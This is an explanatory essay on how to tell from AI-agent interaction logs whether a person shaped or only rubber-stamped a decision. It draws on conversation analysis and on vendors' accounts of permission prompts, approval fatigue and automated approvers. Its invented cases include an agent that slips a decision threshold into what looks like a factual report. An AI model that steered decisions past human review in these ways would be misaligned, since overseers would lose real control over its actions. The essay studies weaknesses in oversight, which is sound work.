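# Finding where decisions originate when people work with AI agents

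## What it means to ratify or to shape a decision

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. It makes a plan, reads files, runs commands and changes things in other computer systems. Many agents stop at certain points to ask a person for approval, and the software stores the answer in an interaction log, a record of the session's messages, tool calls, approvals, edits and times. The log then shows a human decision, although the agent may have made the choice behind it. One proposed way to tell who made the choice is to read the log turn by turn, as some sociologists read recorded conversations.

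In one invented session, Tom, who looks after a shop's customer database, tells a coding agent that the customer table has become slow. The agent finds that most rows belong to people who have not ordered for two years, writes a command that deletes them, and asks permission to run it. Tom clicks "Yes". In a second invented session, Ruth has the same complaint at another shop. A month ago she wrote a standing rule that no customer with an open refund may be deleted. Today she sets the cut-off at two years and sends back the agent's first plan because it has no backup step. When the agent asks to run its deletion command, Ruth also clicks "Yes".

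In Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, the two approvals would look alike under the default export settings. According to Anthropic's documentation, the approval event contains the name of the tool, the decision "accept", and a code for where the decision came from, here "user_temporary", which covers a one-time "Yes". The export leaves out what Tom and Ruth typed, and it also leaves out the command itself unless an administrator asks for it. Optional tracing adds the time the agent spent waiting for the click, but that could easily mislead, because Ruth knew what was coming and may have answered in two seconds, while Tom may have gone to get a coffee. To tell the sessions apart, an auditor needs the words of each session in order, and in Ruth's case also a rule that nobody typed that day.

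### The parts of the work

Work with an agent runs from instruction to plan, tool calls, permission prompts, output, review and sign-off, often looping back to earlier steps. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on what people do during this process. It draws on interviews with 17 developers in the summer of 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, the interviewers' own company, and all 17 described their habits from memory, so the findings indicate what developers do but not how often they do it.

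Developers instruct agents through deny lists and files of standing rules as well as the message that opens a session. One interviewee called his instruction file "the most important asset". By default, Claude Code's export includes the length of each prompt but not its text. Ruth's month-old rule is not a message in today's session, so it would probably appear only if her administrator had chosen to store the full requests sent to the model.

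People argue with agents mostly over the plan. Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues split the task into small pieces, wrote the crucial lines of code themselves and gave them to the agent, or asked it why it had proposed two classes when one might do. Usage figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) fit this pattern. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of its requests to carry out a single action. If the log includes message text, it contains the plan and the objections to it.

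The tool calls come next. These are single actions, such as reading a file or running a command. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, one prompt from a person set off around ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred. The log can show which tool each call used, how long it took, whether it succeeded and how large the result was. This is the densest part of the record, and people are mostly absent from it, since the developers in the interviews rarely watched an agent while it worked.

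A permission prompt is an agent's request for approval of one action before it runs. In the review described by *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), the system pauses the action, shows the reviewer some context, records the decision and resumes accordingly. The reviewer need not be a person. A saved rule can answer the prompt, which Claude Code logs as "config" without indicating which rule or setting matched. Since August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans have started in a mode where an automated classifier vets actions. For Cowork, another of its products, Anthropic can export the classifier's verdict. OpenAI (2026) runs its own coding agent, Codex, with a second agent that approves low-risk requests in the user's place. Reviews are automated in these ways because of the volume of actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*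 (2026) treats approval of every action as impossible once chains of actions grow long, and recommends human decisions at points chosen according to risk. An "accept" in a log may therefore have involved no human, and the recorded source of the decision is the first thing to check.

The output is whatever the agent leaves behind, such as changed files or a report. Review means reading and testing that output. One of the interviewed developers reads and approves every line, while another lets the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Reading leaves little trace. The log lists the tests the agent ran, but not an hour someone spent reading the changed files in another window. Sign-off, where somebody accepts the work on the organisation's behalf, often happens in a different system. At most, Claude Code's export links to the sign-off through the identifier of a commit, which is a saved version of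 the code.

Fuller logs do help. OpenAI points out that ordinary security logs mostly show what happened on a machine, and that prompts and approval decisions help explain why. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a single scientist guided a team of agents through measurement and analysis. The paper goes further than OpenAI by treating the complete logs, including the messages between agents, as evidence of how responsibilities were distributed. This is plausible for instructions and proposals, which are messages, but less so for attention, which may not leave a message.

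### Ratifying and shaping

Ratifying a proposal means accepting it without changing it or examining it in a way that could have changed it. Shaping a decision means affecting its content, by proposing, amending, constraining, rejecting or informed acceptance. Tom ratified his deletion, whereas Ruth had already shaped hers when the prompt appeared.

Informed acceptance is the item on that list that may not show up in a log. Suppose Tom's colleague Anneke had been at the keyboard and typed exactly what he typed, but checked the two-year figure against the order history before clicking "Yes", and would have refused if it had been wrong. Her log could still be identical to Tom's, because the figure was right and their responses would have differed only if it had been wrong.

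For the same reason, a high approval rate proves little by itself. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of those commands are probably harmless, and a careful reader would approve them too. A test the company ran with 1,053 paid testers is more telling. It replaced the text of one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than Tom would about his customers. Even so, most of them probably weren't examining what they approved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had already described this pattern as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve after enough prompts.

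A person can also really examine a decision but only look at part of it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) draws on research into anchoring, which found that people agree more readily with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Anneke might honestly check the two-year figure but never ask whether deleting customers was the right way to fix a slow table.

Both terms apply to single decisions, since a person can shape one and ratify the next within a minute. A claim that "the human decided" should therefore specify which decision. Tom did shape something when he asked for a faster table, and Ruth surely ratified dozens of small choices about how the command would run. Anthropic's study of sessions separates planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) from execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run).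 Its classifier attributes about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions to people.

### Four questions that run together

The phrase "human in the loop" is too broad to establish much about a person's part in a decision. The roles listed in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) include setting a goal, approving a plan, confirming a transaction, watching the work, intervening in it, inspecting the result and investigating afterwards. Most disputes about whether a human "really" decided involve four separate questions: who first proposed the option, who could have stopped it, who examined it and who answers for it.

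In Tom's session, each of them has a different answer. The agent proposed deleting the inactive customers, and Tom could have stopped it at the prompt. Anneke was the only person who examined the command, but she did so the next morning, when it had already removed people who were still owed refunds. The shop's head of data, who was on holiday, is accountable to the customers for their records. The approval event identifies only Tom, who neither proposed the deletion nor examined the command.

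The questions also call for different evidence. A full-text log can often show who proposed what, though an agent may just be repeating an idea that the user hinted at earlier. The power to stop an action depends on having the time and means to do so, as well as a button. If an agent has already done something irreversible by the time it asks, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* classes the exchange as notification rather than control. People can also exercise this power without approving each action. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with some 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Counting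 only approvals would suggest that experienced users had given up control, even though some of them now exercise it by interrupting.

Examination is the hardest of the four to establish, because a person can examine a decision without saying anything. Contracts, job descriptions and legal duties of oversight usually determine who answers for a decision, and nobody could work that out from the messages.

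### Two traditions of reading recorded conduct

Conversation analysis is the study of recorded interaction that works out what each turn does from its place in the sequence and from how the next turn treats it. It began with the American sociologist Harvey Sacks, whose early lectures the *Introduction to Sacks Lectures on Conversation Volume 1* dates to the academic year 1964–5. Rockland (2026), in *A Reminiscence of Harvey Sacks 1968–1975*, recalls him teaching students how to record, transcribe and study ordinary conversations. Conversation analysts wanted to know how people manage to take turns, as *Turn Construction and Conversational Organization* (1989) explains, whereas other researchers of the time sorted turns into categories and compared groups by the totals. Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson's *Simplest systematics for the organization of turn-taking for conversation* (1974) gives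 the analysts' central argument for staying with the recording. Someone who answers a question shows the other speaker that they took it as a question, and the analyst can see this as well as the speaker can. The paper calls this a "proof procedure", because the check on the analyst's reading is in the data. If an agent writes "I'll delete everything older than two years" and the user replies "why two?", the reply treats the figure as open to discussion, whereas a reply of "yes" does not. What either user privately thought plays no part in the analysis. In Jefferson's *Work Remarks*, an index to Sacks's lectures, the entry for the first lecture includes the advice not to worry about whether speakers are "thinking".

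Workplace studies apply a related outlook to jobs, closely observing how people work with colleagues, tools and documents. They grew out of ethnomethodology, which Whittle and Mueller's *Ethnomethodology* defines as the study of the practical methods by which members of a group organise themselves. Harold Garfinkel, who founded the field and published *Studies in Ethnomethodology* in 1967, held that people produce social order as they go, by making their actions recognisable to one another. Researchers in this tradition prefer settings that would exist without them, and distrust interviews and experiments as evidence of how work gets done. Their material includes field notes and documents, and the branch presented in Llewellyn and Hindmarsh's *Work and organisation in real time* also uses audio and video that researchers can replay. Rawls's *Harold Garfinkel, Ethnomethodology and Workplace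 Studies* (2008) retells an example from Christian Heath and Paul Luff, in which British doctors refused to use an expensive computerised record system and kept to their old notes of two or three lines per visit. In those notes, doctors could put a complaint in quotation marks to signal that the next doctor shouldn't take it too seriously, or signal something similar by writing a trivial treatment below a grave complaint. The new records were more complete, but the doctors could not read them in the way they needed to.

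That case should caution anyone who hopes to audit a log by adding more fields to it. It also shows why these researchers don't try to establish motives. The doctors had only what was written on the page, and in Garfinkel's view everyone who has to make sense of a colleague is similarly limited to what they can see. Rawls locates an action's meaning in the visible sequence, not in the mind. Ethnomethodologists also decline to judge whether the people they study got things right, a policy they call indifference. In Whittle and Mueller's courtroom example, the researcher would describe how a jury reaches its verdict without asking whether the verdict was correct. This policy suits an auditor badly, because auditing Tom's approval means asking whether he was right to give it.

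### Six views of where a decision comes from

The first view is that a close, turn-by-turn reading of a single log is enough to show who decided, because the components of a joint decision are visible in how each message responds to the one before. The second is that decisions form outside the log, in meetings, habits and rules like Ruth's, so even a perfect reading of the messages starts too late. The third is that whoever sets the options decides, so the deletion would be credited to Tom's agent even if Tom had picked it from the agent's list of five. The fourth is that researchers can count contributions across many logs, which reveals patterns over thousands of cases but loses the detail of each one. The fifth is that only an experiment shows influence, because no record of what happened contains what would have happened had one party contributed something else. The sixth is that authority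 and the power to intervene are what count, whoever had the idea, so there is no need to search for an origin.

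## The view that turn-by-turn analysis shows who decided

When two people decide something together, each has to show the other their position, or neither would know that they had agreed. A recording preserves what they showed each other, so on this view a careful reader of a full-text log could tell who decided in Tom's session and in Ruth's. The log would show that Ruth objected to the agent's first plan and that Tom did not.

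### From proposal to action

The analyst begins by finding the proposal, a turn that names a course of action and makes it depend on the other party's approval. Stevanovic (2012), in *Establishing joint decisions in a dyad*, separates proposals from announcements, which report a decision already made, and from advice, which leaves the decision to the person who receives it. "I've deleted the old rows" is an announcement, "you might want to delete the old rows" is advice, and "shall we delete the old rows?" is a proposal. The right to decide lies with somebody different in each. Agents produce all three, sometimes within one message, so the analyst needs to check the wording first.

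Next the analyst works out what response would be expected after the proposal. A proposal and its acceptance form an adjacency pair, two linked turns where the first makes the second expected. When the expected response is missing, people notice and draw conclusions, as they do when a greeting gets no reply. If someone follows a proposal with a remark about lunch, the proposal is unlikely to be accepted, even though nobody has refused it.

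Following the proof procedure, the analyst then reads the next turn as evidence of how the recipient understood the proposal. A recipient who replies "Which rows?" treats it as unclear, and one who replies "fine" treats it as ready to accept. The proposer can still correct a misunderstanding, for example by explaining that they were only thinking aloud. Stevanovic (2013) cautions in her doctoral dissertation, *Deontic Rights in Interaction*, that people sometimes avoid taking up something they understood because they want the conversation to go elsewhere. The next turn is therefore evidence of the understanding the recipient showed publicly, which may differ from the one they held privately.

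Finally, the analyst follows the sequence until someone acts on the proposal or everyone drops it. In the meetings Stevanovic studied, acting usually meant writing the decision on a notepad. The equivalent action in an agent's log would usually be a tool call.

### Three ways a proposal can end

Stevanovic studied 15 video-recorded planning meetings, about ten hours in all, from seven congregations of the Evangelical Lutheran Church in Finland. In the meetings, pastors chose hymns and arranged services with cantors, the church's musicians. The setting suits the question because neither is clearly in charge. The pastor is responsible for the whole service and the cantor for its music, so they have to work out as they go who may decide what.

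Stevanovic examined 297 sequences that began with a proposal and concluded that a proposal becomes a joint decision when the recipient does three things. The recipient shows that they know what the proposal is about, which Stevanovic calls access. They give a positive evaluation of their own, which she calls agreement. And they display commitment to the future action. Each step depends on the one before; for example, a recipient can't evaluate a hymn without knowing which hymn is being proposed.

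In one meeting the pastor suggests hymn thirty-three. The cantor turns the pages until she finds it, says she had been looking at the same one, and adds "let's take it". Both write it down. In another meeting the cantor has doubts about the pastor's wish to add the first verse of a spring hymn. She sings a line of it to herself and then accepts, using a Finnish particle that marks a concession, because this way the spring will be included as well. The second case is probably more useful for separating ratifying from shaping. The cantor changed nothing, but the reason she gave shows that she judged the verse for herself, which makes this a visible case of informed acceptance.

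A proposal can also lapse without anyone rejecting it, which Stevanovic calls a non-decision. In one example, a cantor sang the tune of a hymn that might suit a summer service. The pastor asked what it was and, on hearing some of the words, placed it in the hymnal's section on the Creation. After reading for a while, she started complaining about the hymns in a different section. The cantor looked for the hymn and read out its number, but the pastor never came back to it, and after 16 seconds of silence the cantor conceded that other hymns would do. Other proposals in the meetings failed at other points. A pastor who had been off duty for months said with a laugh that she no longer remembered the form of prayer under discussion, so she never reached access. Another pastor praised a hymn as well known but not overused, but never suggested that they sing it.

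The remaining outcome is a unilateral decision, in which the recipient goes along with the plan but skips access, agreement or both. In one meeting, a cantor suggests replacing the organ prelude with a choir song, "My Dear Finland". The pastor says "yea" twice, checks where in the service it would come, and writes down the title. The cantor then asks whether she knows the song, and it turns out she hasn't considered it at all, so he explains at length where it comes from. In another meeting, a cantor proposes dropping the closing hymn to keep the service under an hour. The pastor says "yea", then "let's leave the closing hymn out", and deletes it from the list on her computer. She never says whether she thinks this is a good idea, though the cantor gives her several more chances.

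Stevanovic attributes such decisions to the proposer, and the other person's role in them is very close to ratifying. The pastor deleted the hymn herself, much as Tom clicked "Yes" himself, but Stevanovic still attributes the decision to the cantor.

The analysis fits work with agents imperfectly, though. A proposal in these meetings presupposes that both people have a right to decide, whereas only one person answers a permission prompt, and that person may simply refuse. Tom has no duty to decide anything jointly with software. Most of the proposals also concerned services some days away, so the participants had to settle them in words, while an agent can run a command as soon as somebody approves it. An auditor who borrows the three components should probably use them as a list of what an acceptance must contain to count as more than going along, and worry less about whether the decision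 was joint.

### The right to decide and the right to know

Deontic authority is the right to determine what will be done, as people claim and grant it in interaction. *Deontic Authority in Interaction* (Stevanovic and Peräkylä, 2012) introduced the idea into the close study of recorded talk. Epistemic authority is the right to be treated as the one who knows about a matter. Stevanovic's dissertation distinguishes the two by whether the speaker's words are supposed to match the world or the world is expected to come to match the words. A plumber who reports that a boiler is beyond repair is claiming epistemic authority, while the owner of the house claims deontic authority by saying that the boiler will be removed. Both kinds of authority are limited to a certain field and exist only as far as other people accept them.

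One way to claim the right to decide is through wording. A student who tells a supervisor "I'll submit my dissertation now" claims more than one who asks "do you think that I could submit my dissertation now?" But if the student says the first sentence to his mother, he may be claiming nothing, because the decision was never hers. The strength of a claim depends partly on who the speakers are to each other, and Stevanovic uses knowledge of that relationship in her analysis. She admits that this may look somewhat radical in a field that prefers to explain talk only by what the participants observably do. It is also awkward for anyone who expects a log to be enough, since the log may not show what the person at the keyboard is entitled to decide.

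Stevanovic and Peräkylä focus on cases where the second speaker accepts the plan, so that only the right to make it is at issue. They call it deontic congruence when the second speaker accepts the share of rights that the first speaker's turn gives them, and incongruence when the second speaker resists it. Suppose a pastor announces that the choir will sing first. If the cantor answers "alright" (*selvä* in Finnish), she accepts that the pastor decides. If she answers "I see" (*aha*), she treats the announcement as news that doesn't bind her. "That's a good idea" may be the most resistant of the three replies, even though it sounds the warmest, because she claims a say in the plan by evaluating it when nobody had asked for an evaluation.

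A permission prompt normally produces congruence, because the agent gives the person the right to decide by asking, and the person uses that right by saying "yes". This is why a bare approval looks so much like a human decision. Tom's approval shows that he had the right to decide and used it, but it doesn't show whose plan it was or whether he judged it.

The agent often has more authority on the facts, because only it has read all the files. In the church meetings, people were careful not to claim expertise in someone else's field. One cantor said that a hymn "certainly" fitted the theme of the day, then immediately corrected herself to "probably", since theology was the pastor's field. Agents and their users have no such settled boundary. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an argument by Hauswald (2025) that AI can function as an epistemic authority, and experiments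 by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than people who stayed engaged with the reasoning. A person who makes every decision but accepts all the agent's facts without checking them may have little effect on what gets decided.

Having the right to decide doesn't guarantee access either. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) found that conversations broke down more often when people wanted research, analysis or comparison than when they wanted to look up a simple fact. But breakdowns were also common when people were learning about finance, where they handed over little judgement and kept the decision but still struggled to follow the answer.

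An adviser can also steer a decision without claiming any right to make it. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) applies Stevanovic and Peräkylä's framework to advice about relationships. Members of an online community tell people "you can leave", while language models tend to acknowledge the difficulty and suggest an open conversation or couples counselling, which assumes the relationship will continue. Human professionals do something similar. *It's your choice to make* (Toerien, 2026) describes clinicians who give patients the decision while pursuing a recommended option. An analyst who coded only who had the right to decide would miss the steering in both cases.

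### A worked example

The following log is invented. Farid runs the office of a small adult-education college and uses an agent that can read enrolments, change the timetable and send email.

| Turn | What happens | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Farid asks the agent to cut the college's losses on evening classes. | Request. He sets the goal and leaves the means open. |
| 2 | The agent opens the enrolment list. | Preparation. Farid may never see what it read. |
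| 3 | The agent reports that five classes have fewer than six students each, and lists them. | Informing. The agent takes the position of the one who knows. |
| 4 | Farid asks whether the figures include people who enrolled by post. | Question. He seeks access to the figures and does not yet take them as given. |
| 5 | The agent answers that they do. | Answer. Farid now has access to the figures, if the answer is true. |
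| 6 | The agent proposes cancelling the five classes and emailing the students, and asks whether to proceed. | Proposal. Acceptance, refusal or amendment should follow, and the right to decide is Farid's. |
| 7 | Farid replies, "Yes, go ahead." | Commitment, with no evaluation of the plan. |
| 8 | The agent cancels the five classes and emails 21 students. | The proposed action, unchanged. |
| 9 | The agent reports that it has finished. | Informing. The matter is closed unless Farid reopens it. |
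| 10 | Farid asks which rooms are now free. | New request. He treats the decision as settled. |

Farid did more than Tom. He set the goal, and his question about postal enrolments could have changed the figures. But he asked it before there was a plan, so it gave him access only to the numbers, not to the idea of cancelling classes in response. When the plan came, he skipped agreement and committed himself to it. In Stevanovic's terms, the cancellation was the agent's unilateral decision.

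The coding also shows that the agent set the threshold below which there are too few students, which was six. This is easy to miss because the agent did so in turn 3, inside what looked like a report of facts. Reports don't call for approval, so Farid was never asked to accept or refuse the threshold, and an auditor who looked only at permission prompts would never find it.

In another version of the exchange, the first six turns and their coding are the same, but in turn 7 Farid writes "Yes, but keep the Thursday sign-language class, because two of the students need it for work" instead of "Yes, go ahead". His reply now contains all three components. He shows access by picking out one of the classes on the list. He shows partial agreement by accepting cancellation as a remedy but rejecting it in one case. His commitment comes with a condition. The reason he gives is what conversation analysts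 call an account, an explanation that speakers give for an action, typically when refusing or amending. It draws on something the agent could not have learned from the enrolment figures.

The division of rights also shifts. When Farid said "Yes, go ahead", he used the right the agent had given him by asking, the right to allow or stop a finished plan. With the condition, he claims a right to decide what the plan is. This is arguably a mild case of deontic incongruence, although no user would think of it as a dispute.

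Whether he shaped the outcome still depends on what the agent does in turn 8. His condition took effect if the agent cancels four classes and leaves the sign-language class alone, but made no difference if it cancels all five. An analyst who stopped at his reply would code the two sessions alike, because the reply is the same in both.

The other four classes are harder to judge. Someone who singles out one item on a list has probably looked at the rest, so the amended reply is some evidence that Farid examined them too. But he may have thought of the sign-language class only because one of its students had spoken to him that morning. The safest conclusion is that he shaped the decision about that class and may or may not have ratified the rest.

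### When people treat a machine as an agent

The table presents the agent as a party that reports, answers and proposes. A conversation analyst would want evidence that Farid treated it as one too. In *When a Robot Comes to Life* (2022), Pelikan, Broth and Keevallik studied 60 seconds of video in which a Swedish family plays with Cozmo, a palm-sized toy robot. They count the robot as an agent only where a person's next action treats it as one.

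By this test, Cozmo's status changes several times within the minute. The robot rolls up to a visitor called Niklas and says his name, and he treats the sound as a greeting by answering "yeah, hello", which Pelikan and colleagues call autonomous agency. A teenager, Oskar, then uses the phone that controls the robot to make it call his sister by a garbled version of her name, and the family laughs at this as a prank by boy and robot together (hybrid agency). When the robot fails to return the sister's fist bump, Oskar explains that it doesn't want to (ascribed agency). Shortly afterwards, Niklas covers its "eyes" with a finger to see if it will react (potential agency), and the sister points out its little camera, as one might with any gadget (non-agency).

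Users might change how they treat a coding agent or an office agent in similar ways. Farid treats the agent as someone who knows when he asks about postal enrolments, but it may be treated as a tool when it is later ordered to list the free rooms. An analyst therefore needs evidence at each turn to say that "the agent proposed it", because a user might take the same sentence as a colleague's proposal in one session and as a machine's list of options in another.

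The study closest to a modern agent is *Can AI explain AI?* by Klowait, Erofeeva and colleagues (2024). They recorded 77 people trying to understand a small simulation in which cats learn to dodge falling hotdogs. A chatbot next to the simulation, built on the language model GPT-4, could explain how it worked. The chatbot functioned as an explainer only when people engaged with it as one. In one session, a wife wondered aloud whether the AI was playing for the hotdogs or the cats, and her husband typed a question about who it wanted to win. The chatbot replied that it had no preferences, but also mentioned that the cats, controlled by an AI, improve their ability. The wife read that part aloud and concluded that the "AI plays for cats".

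In another session, two participants had worked out a procedure of pressing the reset button to start each test. They followed it carefully and confirmed to each other that it now worked, but the button restarted the simulation and returned all the settings to their defaults. Sequential analysis is therefore seriously limited as a tool for auditors. It can show in detail that people were examining something and how they made sense of it, but an auditor may not be able to tell from the sequence that they got it wrong. If the agent's answer about postal enrolments was false, Farid only appeared to have access, even though he met all the coding criteria.

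Conversation analysts have hardly begun to study decisions made with AI. *AI in situated action* (Mlynář, de Rijk and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 53 ethnomethodological and conversation-analytic studies of people dealing with AI, published between 1994 and 2022. Of these, 27 were about robots, 13 about voice interfaces, nine about animated characters and only two about chatbots. Eleven used recordings of interactions that would have happened without the researchers. The three topics that stood out were how encounters open and close, how people handle miscommunication, and non-verbal conduct such as gaze. Decision-making was not among them. The last search was in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, and the reviewers expected more work on language models to follow. The review also left out much ethnomethodological work that did not analyse recorded interaction.

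Some of the findings that Mlynář and colleagues describe are relevant to approval. They report that Fischer and colleagues (2019) found that users of voice interfaces who ran into complicated trouble tended to get the exchange moving again without resolving the misunderstanding. Stommel and colleagues (2022) saw people in interviews with a robot change their answers so that its script could continue. In an experiment by Corti and Gillespie (2016), people who believed they were talking to a chatbot tried less often to clear up misunderstandings than those who believed they were talking to a person. None of these studies involved an agent asking for permission, but if people give up on being understood to keep a machine going, they may well approve plans for the same reason.

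### What a click leaves out

People seldom turn a proposal down outright. *Analyzing Human Heuristics and Strategies in Everyday Decision-Making Conversations* (Kang, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) examined 955 Korean conversations about food and travel, using GPT-4 to code them after checking its coding against human judgement. Of 5,785 responses, 1.9% were explicit rejections. Another 38.1% resisted indirectly, by suggesting something else, giving a reason for disliking the idea, avoiding the question or putting it off. An approve button can't record any of these indirect responses. Anthropic's users refuse few requests for single actions, which looks like near-total agreement, but the Korean conversations would look the same if only explicit rejections were counted. The comparison is loose, since choosing lunch with a friend calls for more tact than dealing with software, but it suggests that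 a prompt offering only approval or refusal could record many doubts as approvals.

A log also omits delay and tone, so a reluctant "yes" looks the same as an eager one. Stevanovic cites earlier work by Houtkoop (1987), who found that people tend to accept a proposal immediately and to postpone rejecting one. In Stevanovic's own recordings, when a recipient approved a plan quietly and with little movement in pitch, the participants kept talking before they wrote the decision down, and even then they didn't treat the matter as closed. The same words could settle a matter at once when somebody spoke them with more energy.

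It also matters whether the other party can be held to what it agrees to. A cantor who agrees on a hymn will have to explain herself if she plays something else on Sunday. *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (2026) separates functional agency, which is performance that has consequences, from accountability, which is an obligation to justify what one did and bear the consequences. Farid's agent clearly has functional agency, since its cancellations affected 21 students, but it has nothing to lose if they were a mistake. *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) points out that a model's apology need not express remorse. Similarly, Farid can take "I'll keep the Thursday class" as a sign of what the agent is likely to do, but not as the promise it would be from a colleague.

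This objection is weaker than it first appears, because Stevanovic's three components describe what the recipient of a proposal does, and in a permission prompt the recipient is the person. An auditor can look for Farid's access, agreement and commitment whether or not the agent is capable of them. The agent's lack of commitment matters more over time, for instance if it has lost the condition by next week's session.

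The greater loss, to my mind the greatest one for an auditor, would be easy to overlook because it concerns turns that never happen.

In both of the unilateral decisions from the church meetings, the proposer noticed that access or agreement was missing and tried to get it. One cantor asked whether the pastor knew the song, and the other kept returning to the closing hymn. Agents generally accept the first "yes" and continue working, so the log lacks the turns that would have shown that a person lacked access or hadn't agreed.

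### What the log still holds

A full-text log still records much that an approval event does not, and edits are the most useful part. If someone changes a command before letting it run, the difference between the two versions is their contribution, and the analyst doesn't have to infer it from tone. The analyst does have to read the change, because correcting the spelling in an email to students is a smaller decision than changing who receives it.

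Questions show which part of a proposal somebody tried to get access to, but they are less reliable signs that a decision is coming. In all three of Stevanovic's examples of non-decisions, the recipient first responded with a question, which helped them move away from the proposal without refusing it. A person can also ask sensible questions and still miss a fault that gives no outward sign.

An account is more useful when it depends closely on the details of the proposal, because it would be harder to give without having examined them. "Looks good, nice and clear" would fit almost any plan, but Farid's remark that two students need the class for work fits only this one and contains information that the agent lacked.

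Timing is the weakest of these signs, since Tom may have been getting a coffee during a long wait, but very short waits are still useful to an auditor. Nobody can read a 900-word plan in three seconds, so a person who approves one that quickly did not read it through at the prompt, though they may already have known the plan, as Ruth did.

These traces are much better evidence that someone shaped a decision than that they merely ratified it. A condition that changes what the agent does next is strong evidence of shaping, but a bare "yes" is weak evidence of ratifying, because Anneke's would look the same as Tom's. A conversation analyst might leave out a check she kept to herself because it was never part of the interaction, which is reasonable in a study of how people decide together. An auditor can't leave it out, because the audit is meant to establish whether she would have prevented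 a wrong deletion.

What people do afterwards sometimes shows whether they had access. If Farid's next message had been "which classes were those?", it would show that he lacked access when he approved the plan, just as the cantor's question showed that the pastor lacked it when she wrote down a song she hadn't considered. If he had instead asked the agent to offer students from one cancelled class places in another class covering the same material, it would show that he knew what he was cancelling, at least by the time he asked.

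## The view that decisions form outside the log

Suppose the staff of Farid's college met a week before his session and agreed to stop running evening classes with fewer than six students. Somebody wrote the new minimum at the top of the enrolment list, where the agent read it in turn 2. The agent then proposed what the staff had already agreed, and Farid said "Yes, go ahead" to a plan he had spent an hour arguing about at the meeting. The ten turns would be the same, but the earlier coding of them would be wrong, because the agent neither set the threshold nor decided on the cancellation unilaterally.

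Researchers who study workplaces think people settle much of their work in small steps, through talk, glances and documents, and often call the result a decision only afterwards. So anyone who wants to know where a decision came from has to look at the work around the session with the agent.

### Decisions that people find afterwards

Some of the best-known evidence comes from a chapter of Garfinkel's *Studies in Ethnomethodology* based on interviews with jurors about how they had reached their verdicts. Garfinkel concluded that they relied mostly on the everyday reasoning they had brought with them, rather than on the legal rules, and that they worked out what made their verdict correct only after reaching it. In the interviews, they made their deliberations sound closer to the official rules than they had been. Similarly, if somebody asked Tom next week why he approved the deletion, he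 would probably give a sensible reason, but he might have put it together after hearing the question.

According to Llewellyn and Hindmarsh, Fleetwood (2005) objected that ethnomethodologists confuse people's accounts of an event with the event, and thought that Garfinkel was mistaken about the jurors. Llewellyn and Hindmarsh reply that ethnomethodologists may sympathise with Fleetwood's position more than he realises. That seems right, since Garfinkel's conclusion depends on a difference between what the jurors did and what they later said. Llewellyn and Hindmarsh prefer recordings to reconstructions, so the people who argue that decisions form outside the record mostly want better records of how decisions are made.

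Plans are another poor guide to what people did. Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, argued that a plan made in advance has to be vague, because nobody can foresee the circumstances, and that a plan reconstructed afterwards leaves out whatever people improvised. She borrowed an example from anthropology. A European navigator charts a course and tries to stay on it. A navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, starts with only a destination and responds to the wind, the waves and the stars. He can point to the destination at any moment but can't describe the course. Suchman thought all action responds to circumstances in this way, including the European's, and that the chart makes this hard to see.

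Suchman's case study was a large photocopier with a computerised "expert" that guided people through copying jobs. The designers had assumed that people act on plans and that the machine could recognise those plans. But the machine could register only actions that changed its own state, such as pressing a button. Her transcripts therefore separate the user actions the machine could detect from those it could not. When two users discussed what an instruction meant, the machine could not detect the discussion, and a log of its events would have omitted it.

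Even in meetings, which people hold partly to make decisions, there may be no single turn at which they decide. In *The Business of Talk* (1994), Deirdre Boden found that people in organisations keep clarifying and revising incomplete information as they talk, and move towards a decision through many small exchanges. Llewellyn and Hindmarsh count the book among the few early studies of organisations to use lasting records of people at work.

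Glances can matter as much as talk. Heath and Luff (1991), in *Collaborative Activity and Technological Design*, studied the control rooms of the London Underground, where staff share a display of train positions and monitors showing the platforms. AcaWiki's summary of the paper describes a controller who was on the phone and paying no attention to a crisis on the line. An assistant looked rapidly back and forth between the display and a monitor to get the controller's attention. If a controller responds to such a hint, a log of commands would show only the response. Heath and Luff's work on clinics supports the same point for documents, since the quotation marks in British doctors' notes conveyed doubt only to readers who knew the practice.

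Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues (1995) go further in *Opening up Decision Making* and doubt that there is always a decision to find. They define a decision as a commitment to action, and argue that researchers usually start from an action, such as buying a computer, and assume that somebody must have decided on it beforehand. But they quote a General Motors executive who often didn't know when a decision had been made there and couldn't remember a committee voting. Usually someone summed up a developing position, and the others nodded or stated their terms. Langley and colleagues also retell a story about the top managers of another car company, who hired consultants to find out who had decided to introduce a major new model. Perhaps nobody had. Somebody may have made a clay model, somebody else may have seen what it would mean for the engineering, and the car may have emerged from thousands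 of small steps like these.

Paper records can make such a process look tidier than it was. In a hypothetical example from Langley and colleagues, the minutes of a board meeting record the decision to build a factory, but the owner had decided six months earlier, when she visited the site. Researchers who rely on documents tend to study the decisions that produce documents. Langley and colleagues suspect this is why researchers studied the purchase of data-processing equipment more often than any other "strategic" decision. They see a similar bias towards studying bureaucratic organisations, where someone must commit formally before anyone else may act.

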